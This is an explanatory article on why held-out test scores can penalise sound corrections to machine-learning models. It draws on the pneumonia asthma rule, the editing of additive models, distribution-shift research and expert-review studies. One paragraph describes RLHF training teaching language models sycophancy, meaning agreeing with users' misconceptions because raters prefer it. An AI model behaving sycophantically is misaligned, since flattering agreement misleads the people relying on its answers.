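# Validating Model Corrections That Same-Distribution Test Data Cannot Reward

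## Why a good correction can lower the test score

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. To build one that estimates a pneumonia patient's risk of death, developers collect records of past patients. Each record lists what the doctors knew when the patient arrived (age, blood pressure, other illnesses) and whether the patient later died. These records are the training data, and the outcome in each record is its label. A fitting procedure adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

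A flexible model can memorise its training data, so a close match on that data proves little. Developers therefore set aside some records, called held-out data, before training and score the model on them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. A held-out score is any performance measure computed on the held-out data, such as accuracy, squared error or agreement with human raters.

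Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, explain when such a score works as a forecast. The average error on the held-out examples estimates the expected error, which is the model's average error over an endless supply of new cases from the same distribution. "Distribution" here means the whole population of possible cases, including how often each kind occurs and how findings relate to labels. Whatever people will use the model for, the estimate is sound if the model had no contact with the held-out examples during training, those examples are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them.

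The forecast works because "all correlations that held at training time will reappear" at test time (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*). Sculley and colleagues count this as the method's great strength, and for most purposes it is. But some correlations are real in the data and still a bad guide to action. The held-out data contain these too, so a model that relies on them scores higher.

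A correction is a deliberate change to a model's behaviour that goes against a pattern in its training data. Developers can make one by editing the model's weights, retraining it or changing its training objective. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the target setting, meaning the conditions under which people will use the model and act on its output.

### The asthma rule

The standard example comes from the 1990s, when researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to find the pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which costs far less and is usually more comfortable for patients with mild cases. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals, with 46 findings on each patient. About 11% of the patients had died.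 The team randomly assigned 9,847 patients to training and 4,352 to testing. The error they cared about most was the share of predicted survivors who in fact died. Eight methods, from logistic regression (a weighted sum of the findings, turned into a probability) to neural networks, were within one percentage point of each other on this measure.

One of the eight was a rule learner, a program that searches the data for if-then statements. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example that predicts low risk if the patient is younger than 23 and has a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. A physician can read a rule like that and object to it. On one of the pneumonia datasets, the program learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, a rule that invited objection. Neither of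 these two papers includes that rule, but *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original project, describes it.

Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but the rule was true of the records. Asthmatic patients usually went directly to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, gives a more cautious account. The project's doctors said that the rule probably reflected a real pattern, and that asthmatics probably also notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. The intensive-care explanation is therefore a very plausible expert judgement, but none of these papers measures how much of the effect it accounts for.

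A model that has learned this pattern will tend to recommend sending asthmatics home without the treatment that made their outcomes good.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues give their AUC on one dataset as 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome above a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These figures match the 0.863 for the best neural network and 0.774 for logistic regression in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). That study used a second, smaller group of 2,287 patients, and its models predicted death, severe complications or certain admissions to intensive care. The gap probably overstates the network's advantage. The same logistic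 regression method scored 0.829 when trained on only 800 cases but 0.774 when trained on all 1,601, perhaps because of how it selected variables. On the larger group of 14,199 patients, the network led by about 0.02.

The network had the higher AUC on both datasets, but the project still set it aside. If the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the network had surely picked it up from the same records. The team could have repaired that fault, but they rejected the network because nobody could look inside it to see what else needed repair. As a hypothetical example, Caruana and colleagues suggest that if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and no one would have known. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight, which the team could set to zero or make positive.

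### Reading and editing an additive model

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients, with the same split into training and test sets and a model that people could read. It is an additive model, in which every finding makes its own separate contribution to the total:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

The log-odds is the logarithm of the probability of death divided by the probability of survival, and β₀ is the baseline, about −2.2 when one patient in ten dies. Each f depends only on one finding or one pair of findings, so it can be graphed. To make a prediction, the model adds the values from all the graphs to the baseline and converts the sum into a probability. A contribution of +1 more than doubles the odds of death. Logistic regression is the special case in which every graph is a straight line; here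 the graphs can curve to fit the data. The fitted model had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs, and reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that averages many decision trees.

The asthma graph again showed asthma lowering the predicted risk. An editor can delete the term, which sets f₂ to zero for everyone, or redraw it so that asthma adds to the risk. Either change leaves the other graphs as they were. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions overall. Because every term in the model was visible, Caruana and colleagues noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to be protective, which the 1990s project had missed. They suspected the same cause and proposed to remove or edit those terms if further investigation confirmed it.

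The 0.857 is the score of the model before any edit, and the paper reports no score for a repaired version. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 5% of the asthmatics in the records died under intensive care and that 20% would have died at home. On held-out asthmatics, a model that predicts 5% has an average squared error of 0.0475, while a corrected model that predicts 20% has an error of 0.07. For asthmatics at home, the corrected model does better, with an error of 0.16 compared with 0.1825 for the original. But the held-out data contain no asthmatics at home, so the correction only increases the squared error on those data. Caruana's lecture slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describe the model as "rewarded with high accuracy on test set" for the asthma term and similar terms.

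Caruana and colleagues also name three repairs that would work on a neural network:

- retrain it without the asthmatic patients;
- remove asthma from the list of findings;
- change the label of every asthmatic to "died", to stand for the intensive care they needed.

They concede that the relabelling confuses care with death. Caruana later opposed removing the finding instead, though that looks cleaner. The 2017 account states that taking such variables out of the data cannot solve the problem, and the slides advise leaving them in, letting the model "become as biased as it can be", and editing it afterwards. A likely reason appears in the 2015 paper, which warns that removing a correlated finding changes the remaining graphs. Without an asthma term, some of the apparent protection could move to wheezing or chronic lung disease, where an editor is less likely to spot it.

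These repairs also lead to different predictions. Deleting the term gives an asthmatic the same prediction as any other patient with the same remaining findings. Redrawing it adds as much risk as the expert thinks right, and the relabelling pushes the prediction towards certain death. The inpatient records cannot be used to tell which prediction is closest to the truth, because every asthmatic in them was in hospital.

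### Right for an insurer, wrong for admissions

The unedited model estimates how likely a patient is to die given the care that hospitals actually provide. Caruana points out that an insurer setting prices or reserves needs this estimate, and that including asthma makes it more accurate. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know how likely the patient is to die if sent home. Whether the model or the correction is right depends on which of these estimates is needed. For the insurer, the asthma edit would be an error, and the drop in held-out score would fairly measure how much worse it made the model.

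In 1997, Cooper and colleagues in Pittsburgh wrote that using their models for admissions required assuming that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low one at home. Asthmatics are a likely exception. The ideal dataset, they wrote, would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but such a trial would be unethical. They concluded that high predictive accuracy was probably a "necessary, but insufficient" condition for a useful decision aid. If accuracy is measured on inpatients, it may not even be necessary, since a model with the asthma term corrected could score slightly lower and be safer to use.

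### Three ways the data can oppose a correction

Past treatment had changed the outcome in the pneumonia records. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) constructs a similar case, in which a cancer centre reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so an accurate model ranks them low and they lose the treatment, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The paper works out the conditions under which such a policy does harm, in a simplified setting with one treatment and one yes-or-no feature. Those conditions do not include the model's performance on historical data, so a high score on such data, even at an outside hospital, does not guarantee that patients benefit.

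A correction that brings a model closer to the quantity that matters can lower its test score if the label is biased or is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the real one. Health-care cost used in place of health need is a well-known example. The pneumonia project also used a proxy, because death in hospital stood in for danger at home. Ambrosino and colleagues had data only on inpatients, so they called the predicted classes "low risk" and "high risk" rather than "outpatient" and "admit". Death also misses many of the serious outcomes of pneumonia. Cooper and colleagues found that 57% of the 79 patients in the 2005 test set who had a dire outcome had not died.

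For language models, the labels are often people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect preference data, which record which of two answers a rater chose, and train the model to give the kind of answer raters prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how a rater may favour an answer because it feels supportive or repeats a misconception the rater shares, and how training can turn this into a general lesson that agreement is good. If developers then correct the model so that it contradicts mistaken users, its agreement with those raters' choices may fall.

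How often raters prefer the more agreeable answer varies between datasets. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded the answers in three preference datasets for how far they validated the user. Ties were the most common result. Otherwise the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset and 1.5 in another. Where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which draws its annotators from five countries. The same correction could therefore lower the score on one set of held-out preferences and raise it slightly on another.

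The held-out score is still useful in some ways even when it counts against a correction, but developers need other kinds of evidence to find out whether the correction helped. Experts can read the model and judge its patterns. Investigators can score it against labels closer to what matters, or test it on pairs of inputs that differ in a single feature. They can sometimes estimate from past records what would have happened under a different decision, or use randomised data to measure it more directly. After release, they can examine the actual outcomes.

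## What the same-distribution score can and cannot show

With squared error, a few lines of algebra give the exact cost of a correction on same-distribution test data. Write Y for the outcome (1 if the patient died, 0 if not), X for the patient's recorded findings and f(X) for the model's prediction. Let m(X) be the true average outcome, in the test distribution, of patients with findings X. For asthmatics in the pneumonia records, m is their death rate under the care they actually received. Then:

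expected squared error of f = average of (Y − m(X))² + average of (f(X) − m(X))²

The proof splits the error Y − f(X) into two parts, Y − m(X) and m(X) − f(X). Squaring their sum gives the two terms above plus twice the product of the parts. Among patients with identical findings, m(X) − f(X) is a fixed number and Y − m(X) averages zero, so the product also averages zero and drops out.

The first term is noise. Two patients with identical findings can have different outcomes, and no prediction based on those findings can match both. The second term, called the excess risk, is the only part a model can change. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) uses the same decomposition to compare errors on test sets with different shares of a minority group. In that setup, the noise is the same on every test set, while the excess risk depends on the minority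 group's share.

A model whose predictions equal m has no excess risk, so any correction to it raises the expected loss by exactly the average squared size of the change. This increase does not depend on why the change was made or on what would happen under other conditions.

Real models only come close to m. If a correction replaces f with g, the loss changes by:

average of (g − f)² + 2 × average of (g − f)(f − m)

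The first term is never negative, but the second is negative when the old model was wrong in the direction the correction repairs. For instance, the old model may have predicted a 5% death rate for a group whose actual death rate was 8%, and the correction raises the prediction. The correction can then improve the held-out score because it also fixes an ordinary error. The more accurate the original model, the closer the second term is to zero and the more likely the correction is to worsen the score.

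### One edit in two worlds

In an invented population of 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 have asthma, and all of those go to intensive care. With the made-up death rates used earlier, 5% of them die there, and 20% would die as outpatients. An editor raises the model's predicted death risk for the asthmatics from 5% to 20%.

By the formula, the edit raises the held-out squared error by (0.20 − 0.05)², or 0.0225, among asthmatics and by a tenth of that, 0.00225, overall. If the same people were outpatients, the edit would lower the error by the same amounts.

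A second world differs from the first only in that asthma is harmless. Asthmatics there notice breathing trouble early, arrive with milder pneumonia, and die at a rate of 5% wherever doctors treat them. Hospitals still send them all to intensive care.

| | Asthma is dangerous | Asthma is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 asthmatics in intensive care | 50 | 50 |
| Deaths per 1,000 asthmatics as outpatients | 200 | 50 |
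| Edit's effect on squared error, held-out inpatients | +0.0225 | +0.0225 |
| Edit's effect on squared error, asthmatic outpatients | −0.0225 | +0.0225 |

The hospital records are the same in both worlds, so the edit gets the same held-out score in both, even though it is a good correction in one and a bad one in the other. Any other measure computed from these records would also be the same in both. Records of the same kind from a million more patients would give a more precise estimate of the 5% but no information about the 20%, which has to come from another source, such as medical judgement, a trial or, under certain conditions, an estimate from past records. Preference data have a similar limit, because with votes alone we cannot separate an answer's quality from a bias that all the raters share.

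Some training methods try to find unreliable patterns automatically, but they face the same obstacle. Invariant risk minimisation takes training data from several sources and penalises the model for relying on patterns whose strength differs between them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) varied the size of that difference in text classification. When there was no difference, the sources were statistically identical and the method was equivalent to ordinary training. As the difference grew, accuracy on shifted data tended to improve. For the asthma rule, records from 78 hospitals are little better than records from one if all 78 send asthmatics to intensive care. Records from a few hospitals that treated them on ordinary wards would be more informative.

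### Predicting the drop in advance

The held-out score can still show whether an edit did what its editor intended. If the original model is accurate, the expected rise in loss is the average of (g − f)², which anyone can compute from the two sets of predictions without the outcomes. For the invented edit, the expected rise is 0.0225 among asthmatics and zero among everyone else.

The measured rise will vary somewhat by chance. Each asthmatic who survives adds 0.0375 to the total, and each who dies subtracts 0.2625. In a test set with 1,000 asthmatics and a true death rate of 5%, between about 36 and 64 will die in 95% of samples, so the average rise in that group should be between about 0.018 and 0.027. A rise of 0.030 would mean that only 25 of the 1,000 had died, in which case the original model was wrong about asthmatics before the edit, and the editor should find out why.

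Cases that the correction was supposed to leave alone are often more revealing. Retraining a neural network can change any patient's prediction, whereas deleting one term of an additive model can change predictions only for patients with that finding. Suppose developers retrain a network to make the asthma correction and the overall loss rises by 0.006 instead of 0.00225. If the loss among asthmatics rises by the predicted 0.0225, the other 9,000 patients, whose predictions were not supposed to change, account for the rest, about 0.0042 each on average. If their old predictions were accurate, shifting every one of them by about 6.5 percentage points would produce the same rise.

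The AUC among asthmatics alone provides another check. An edit that adds the same amount to every asthmatic's log-odds leaves their ranking by predicted risk unchanged, so this AUC should stay the same. If it falls, the edit has damaged the model's ability to tell sicker asthmatics from healthier ones.

These checks depend on the choice of measure. Accuracy counts a patient as a predicted death only when the predicted risk passes some threshold, often 50%. Raising the predicted risk of a thousand patients from 5% to 20% then changes no classification, so accuracy stays the same. Squared error and log loss (a measure that penalises confident mistakes more heavily) both change, because each is lowest when the prediction equals m.

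### When "the test data are wrong" becomes an excuse

Developers can explain any drop in score after the fact by saying that the test data contain the fault they meant to correct, whether they improved the model or broke it. The two-worlds argument makes this problem worse, since it proves that the explanation is sometimes correct and that the score cannot refute it.

It is much harder for developers to wrongly blame the test data for a worse score if they commit to a prediction before they run the test. For the asthma edit, they would write down that hospitals' use of intensive care makes the learned pattern unsafe for admissions, that squared error will rise by 0.018 to 0.027 among asthmatics, and that it will stay the same for all other patients. A rise among asthmatics well outside that range would then count against them, as would a rise among other patients, which they could not blame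 on the asthma data.

Checking the prediction can reveal errors in how the edit was carried out, but not a mistaken belief about asthma. An editor who raised the asthmatics' risk to 40% would predict a rise of 0.1225, and the test would confirm that equally well. The written prediction should therefore also include the outside evidence for the 20% and a result that would lead the developers to withdraw it.

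### Does a higher score usually carry over?

Ordinary distribution shift overlaps with this problem but is different. A model trained at one hospital may do badly at another that has different scanners or older patients. Developers can measure this by collecting labelled cases at the second hospital and scoring the model on them. That test could be misleading for the asthma rule, because if the second hospital also sends asthmatics to intensive care, they will die at a similarly low rate there and the uncorrected model will again score higher. The target setting differs from the records in how doctors treat the patients, and that treatment changes only when somebody acts on the predictions.

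The best general argument for trusting the held-out score comes from research on distribution shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and compared their accuracy on held-out data with their accuracy on shifted data. The two were often almost perfectly correlated. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a straight line accounted for 99.7% of the variation between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on a newly collected one (after a standard rescaling of both). For 162 models that classified satellite images, with shifted images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted data, but the models that did better on held-out data also did better on shifted data. If this pattern always held,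 any correction that lowered the held-out score would be suspect.

The mathematical explanation that Miller and colleagues propose suggests why same-distribution accuracy does not always predict accuracy after a shift. In their simplified setting, the shift moves the data in a random direction, independent of the models. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction rarely lines up with what a particular model has learned, so the shift affects all models in much the same predictable way. The relation can break down if an adversary who knows the models picks the direction. The asthma case has no adversary, but it resembles the adversary's choice more than the random one, because sending asthmatics home removes the treatment that made the learned pattern true.

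Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models look for breast cancer that has spread, models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% at a hospital absent from the training data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied the same images in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten trained networks and retrained only the last layer of each many times, sometimes with a method that pushes the copies to rely on different features. Among copies of the same network, higher held-out accuracy often went with lower accuracy at the new hospital. Four of five other datasets showed the same inverse pattern to some extent.

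Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed it partly because of how they chose their models. Researchers commonly keep only the version with the best held-out score, and the versions they discard may include the ones that do best on other distributions. A developer who rejects every correction that lowers the score can miss improvements in the same way.

### What breaks the relation

A misleading pattern in the data is not enough on its own to make models with higher same-distribution accuracy do worse on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label, then tested them on digits where that correlation was weaker. Networks with higher held-out accuracy also did better on the shifted digits when few training labels were wrong, but did worse when many were wrong and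 the networks had memorised them. Among more than 400 models trained on satellite images, with the region made to correlate with the label, the relation was also negative when the models had memorised wrong labels. It was positive when the labels were clean or training stopped before memorisation was complete.

They argue that a model can only memorise a wrong label by putting weight on features irrelevant to the task. Each of these weights is small and does little harm on held-out data. But if a shift moves many of these features in an unfavourable direction at once, the small effects can add up to a wrong answer. In their simulation of a linear model trained on data with some wrong labels, more training data raised held-out accuracy but lowered accuracy after the shift, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise.

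Models can rely on a misleading pattern and still show a positive relation between accuracy on familiar and shifted data, because a trend across hundreds of models mostly reflects general skill, which helps on both. Testing a correction means comparing one model before and after a single change, so general skill differs little. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) isolates that comparison in a simulation. A model that used only an object's shape was about 85% accurate on both training and shifted data. A model that could also use colour approached 99% on training data where colour nearly always matched the label, and fell to 14% when the match was reversed. Replacing the second model with the first would lower accuracy by about 14 points on the training data and raise it by about 71 on the reversed data.

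Real tasks are rarely this clear-cut, and there is good evidence against removing a feature merely because it does not cause the outcome. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared models that used every available feature with models that used only plausible causes of the outcome, on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education and other fields. On every task, the models with all the features were more accurate in both the original and the new domain. In reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that several of the supposedly causal features had an unstable relation to the outcome, while some non-causal features were stable and therefore useful. A correction needs a specific reason to expect the pattern to fail, such as the intensive-care explanation for asthma.

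### Are the benchmarks testing the right thing?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on misleading patterns, and show that the positive relation disappears when those conditions hold. A benchmark that shows the relation therefore contains no harmful change in the patterns it is supposed to test. Most of the leading datasets they examined show it. Stanford HAI's article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of what such benchmarks miss. A model learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert after the diagnosis, so it could miss untreated patients, who have no tube and most need the diagnosis.

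This argument weakens the case for the held-out score but does not show how often the score misleads. A benchmark with a strong positive relation between held-out and shifted scores may test robustness poorly and still fairly represent the shifts that most models encounter. When a benchmark is used to judge a correction, it matters whether the benchmark's shift breaks the pattern that the correction removes. If it does not, a poor result for the corrected model is not evidence against it, just as a poor result on the original held-out data is not.

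An average over shifted data can also hide subsets where the relation is reversed. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, using images from four datasets, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across models, the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the fifth dataset was 0.86. The team then used an optimisation method to search for a subset of images with the lowest possible correlation, and found one of 55,000 images where it was −0.60.

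Because the method searches for negative correlations, it could have found them by chance. To guard against this, the team chose the images with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. It is less clear what the selected images have in common. One category of lung-lining abnormality was somewhat more frequent among them (68%, compared with 61% overall), but most of the other datasets in the study lacked the patient information needed for such a comparison.

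Checking the worst-scoring group in the held-out data may not solve the problem either. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines models trained on data from several sources when the link between source and label later changes. Over five training runs, worst-group accuracy on held-out data did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy after the change. Five runs are few, but the result fits the decomposition, because a group's held-out score still measures distance from that group's average in the old data.

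Same-distribution scores can be far higher than scores on new data. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tested a language model that classified articles from a popular fake-news dataset and had learned to recognise signs of an article's source. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.999 on held-out articles but averaged 0.26 on topics absent from training. Much of this fall came from the cut-off between "fake" and "real", since the best possible cut-off for the new topics would have given 0.80. The model could still rank the articles fairly well, which matters when choosing a correction.

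In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of pretraining data determined how a language model's loss on one dataset related to its loss on another, while model size and architecture generally had little effect. Correcting a model by changing its pretraining data could therefore take it off the trend its predecessors followed, and their results would then be a poor guide to its performance on other datasets.

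*On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026), the most recent large comparison, suggests that the choice of test data matters more as datasets grow. It covers eight real prediction tasks, including flight delays and bank fraud, with training sets from 10,000 to about ten million examples. Up to about a million examples, performance on same-distribution data and on shifted data (usually from a later period) mostly improved together. Beyond that, when the team chose and tuned neural networks by their same-distribution score, more training data raised that score but worsened predictions on the shifted data in several tasks. When the team instead used validation data from the later conditions, performance on the shifted data generally held steady or improved. Developers of an admissions model cannot get such data until some asthmatics have been treated at home.

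## What expert review can establish

Developers who have no data on asthmatics treated at home can ask doctors about them. Doctors know about asthma from physiology, other research and patients outside the dataset. Experts can review the pattern a model has learned, a proposed correction, or the corrected model's answers. Corrections often start with such a review. Doctors objected to the asthma rule when they read it, and expert testers had doubts about a new version of GPT-4o before OpenAI released it in April 2025.

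The objection to the asthma rule was that hospitals had given asthmatics more intensive care and that asthmatics would die more often without it. Treatment records can confirm or refute the first claim but not the second.

### A physician edits a sepsis model

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program that displays the graphs of an additive model and lets people redraw them. A physician on the team used it on a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was trained and tested on the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital. Its inputs were seven measurements, such as temperature and blood pressure, and 83 keywords from the description of why the child had come in. Its AUC was 0.865 on the held-out fifth of the data. The label recorded whether a child received treatment for sepsis, so children whose sepsis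 the doctors missed were labeled as not having it.

The physician went through the graphs on a video call with three researchers. These are some of the edits:

| What the model had learned | Edit | Physician's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk peaks at a temperature of 96°F | Straight line from 95 to 96.5°F | Nothing in physiology makes 96°F more dangerous than 95°F |
| Risk dips at 103–104°F | Flat line | Doctors may delay treatment while they see whether a fever drug works |
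| Risk goes up and down as breathing gets faster than normal | Smallest changes that stop it from ever falling | Faster breathing should only add to the risk |
| Risk falls when blood pressure is very low for the child's age | Flat line at a high level | A false alarm is safer than a missed case |

For the breathing graph, the physician considered a straight line but rejected it because it would have erased a plateau at moderately fast rates. Those rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who probably do not have sepsis. A programmer without that clinical knowledge might well have drawn the line to tidy the curve.

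The reason for flattening the dip at 103°F is a claim about how patients were treated in the past. Treatment times in the hospital's records might have confirmed it, but Wang and colleagues don't report checking them.

The blood-pressure edit reflects a preference for false alarms over missed cases. Only 19 of the 5,000 children loaded into the program had readings more than 20 points below normal, and the team thought those readings were probably measurement errors. The physician still wanted the model to treat such children as high risk. Wang and colleagues point out that in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, they might edit in the other direction. Measuring the children's actual risk would not settle whether this edit was right, because that also depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case.

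The physician saw each curve before judging it, which weakens the procedure. Some odd features survived because the physician could explain them. For example, risk stayed level between 100 and 104°F, which fever drugs might account for. That explanation is reasonable, but a knowledgeable person can usually think of one for a curve they have already seen.

The team also edited a model of the 14,199 pneumonia patients from the asthma case. In that model, the risk of death dropped sharply after the age of 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. The drop could be due to chance in a small group, or people who live that long may be unusually hardy. The physicians feared that using the model would deprive very old patients of care, so the team gave them the same risk as slightly younger patients. Accuracy fell by 0.0004 on the 5,000 patients loaded into the program, who were a sample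 of the training data, not a held-out set. The edit affected 28 of them, and the fall came from two who had survived but whom the edited model wrongly predicted would die. Whether the edit is right for people over 100 remains open, and Wang and colleagues write that finding the true effect of age would take further causal experiments.

For asthma, they set the effect to zero. They call this step conservative because asthma arguably should raise the predicted risk, and they write that more experiments are needed to see whether to go further. The doctors' knowledge gave the direction of the correction but not its size.

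Wang and colleagues treat accuracy on training and test data as secondary and argue that edited models need testing in their intended use. They planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and track its performance there. Until someone tests the edits this way, they are only plausible corrections by a qualified person.

### Seven data scientists and one loan curve

In the same study, seven data scientists tried the program on a model that predicts whether borrowers from LendingClub, an online lender, will repay. One graph showed how the repayment score varied with an applicant's debt-to-income ratio. The score rose as the ratio went from 0 to 3%, levelled off, and fell between 8% and 40%. The suggested tasks included raising the score at the lowest ratios.

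Five of the seven thought the low scores there made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience of borrowing, but they disagreed about what to do. Two raised the scores. One expected other inputs, such as the number of open accounts, to account for inexperience, and the other did not want the model to "punish people with no debt". Another kept the rise and only smoothed small bumps. A fourth was uncomfortable with changing it and would have asked finance experts first.

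So people who explained the pattern in the same way would have given a debt-free applicant different scores. One of the two who raised the curve also worried about how easy the change was to make: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The program logs changes and shows how each edit affects accuracy and which groups it affects. Wang and colleagues concede that these features don't stop an editor from building in a bias.

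Seven volunteers are too few to show how often professionals disagree, and only four of them worked in finance. The interviews do show that people edit models for reasons other than improving prediction. American lenders must explain refusals to applicants, and two participants had to smooth out strange patterns at work because the resulting explanations would not have made sense. Only one participant reported that such smoothing had improved accuracy after deployment.

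### Do the disputed rules fail elsewhere?

Researchers can test experts' objections as a group. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) asked clinicians for their opinions of a model's rules, then checked whether the model did better on other data without the rules the clinicians disputed.

The model predicted death in hospital for intensive-care patients in Boston. From 24,508 cases between 2001 and 2008, a rule-learning program produced 126 rules, each combining a few findings such as age and heart rate. Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco read every rule and rated, on a five-point scale, whether patients who fitted it were at higher or lower risk than the average patient. This took 41 minutes on average. Unlike the physician with the sepsis graphs, they did not see what the data showed, so they could not explain it after the fact. The team ranked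 the rules by the clinicians' average rating and again by the actual death rate, and measured disagreement as the gap between the two ranks.

The two rankings mostly went together. Where they differed widely, the team looked for the cause and found two faults in the data:

- **Coma scores.** Doctors cannot assess the responsiveness of a patient on a breathing tube, and the database gave such patients the lowest possible score, as if they were in a deep coma. The database's maintainers confirmed this. Patients with low scores and no tube had a death rate of 28%, compared with 19% for patients with tubes.
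- **Blood oxygen.** One measure of oxygen was missing for 54% of patients, nearly all of them without tubes, and the team had filled the gaps with the average value. A reading a little above average then mostly picked out patients with tubes, and the model used it as a sign of the tube. Among patients above that level, 13% of those with tubes died and about 5% of the others. The clinicians had rated high oxygen as a good sign, which it is.

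Other disagreements seem to have been the clinicians' mistakes. They underestimated the danger of high urea and bilirubin in the blood, which earlier research had linked to death. They also overestimated the risk of being over 80 for patients in otherwise fair condition. Gennatas and colleagues count this as an error too, but that is less certain because doctors may admit mainly the fitter patients of that age to intensive care. A disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate, and either side may be wrong.

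Next the team removed rules step by step, starting with the most disputed, and tested the models on three datasets. Removing rules lowered the AUC on held-out patients from the same data. Removing the most disputed rules raised the AUC on those same patients after the maintainers had rebuilt the database and some values had changed, and also on new patients from 2008 to 2012. But a model with only the 53 least disputed rules did worse. Models without the disputed rules also needed about 400 training cases to reach their best performance on the changed data, while models with all the rules needed about 800.

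This is direct evidence that experts' objections can identify patterns that will not last, and that a same-distribution test would reject the correction. Gennatas and colleagues warn that if developers use enough same-distribution data to decide how much weight to give the experts, the best setting will be zero.

The study is less informative about cases like asthma. All the patients came from one hospital, and the outcome measured was always death under the care they received. If that hospital treated asthmatics the same way throughout, removing the asthma rule would have looked like a mistake in both periods. The results support trusting experts about faulty records and patterns that change over time, but do not test experts' beliefs about patients who go without treatment.

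*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with children on ventilators. The team's model predicted whether a child would be successfully off the breathing tube 12 hours later. They trained it on data from one intensive-care unit and tested it there and at a second unit. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated the model's 46 rules.

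| Model | AUC, held-out data from the first unit | AUC, second unit |
|---|---|---|
| All 46 rules | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Without the 3 most disputed rules | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| Without the 11 most disputed rules | 0.808 | 0.796 |

Removing three rules produced a small gain at the second unit (95% interval 0.002 to 0.013) and a loss at the first that could be due to chance. Removing eleven produced a statistically clear loss at the first unit and a gain at the second that could be due to chance. Digitale and colleagues had no third dataset for choosing how many rules to remove, so the result for three is the best of the seven versions they tried, though all seven beat the original model at the second unit. They consider the gain too small to matter clinically. The two units also belong to the same health system, and the survey went to staff at both, so some raters may have known how the second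 unit worked. Another limitation is that the label mostly reflected when clinicians chose to remove the tube, not when a child could first have managed without it.

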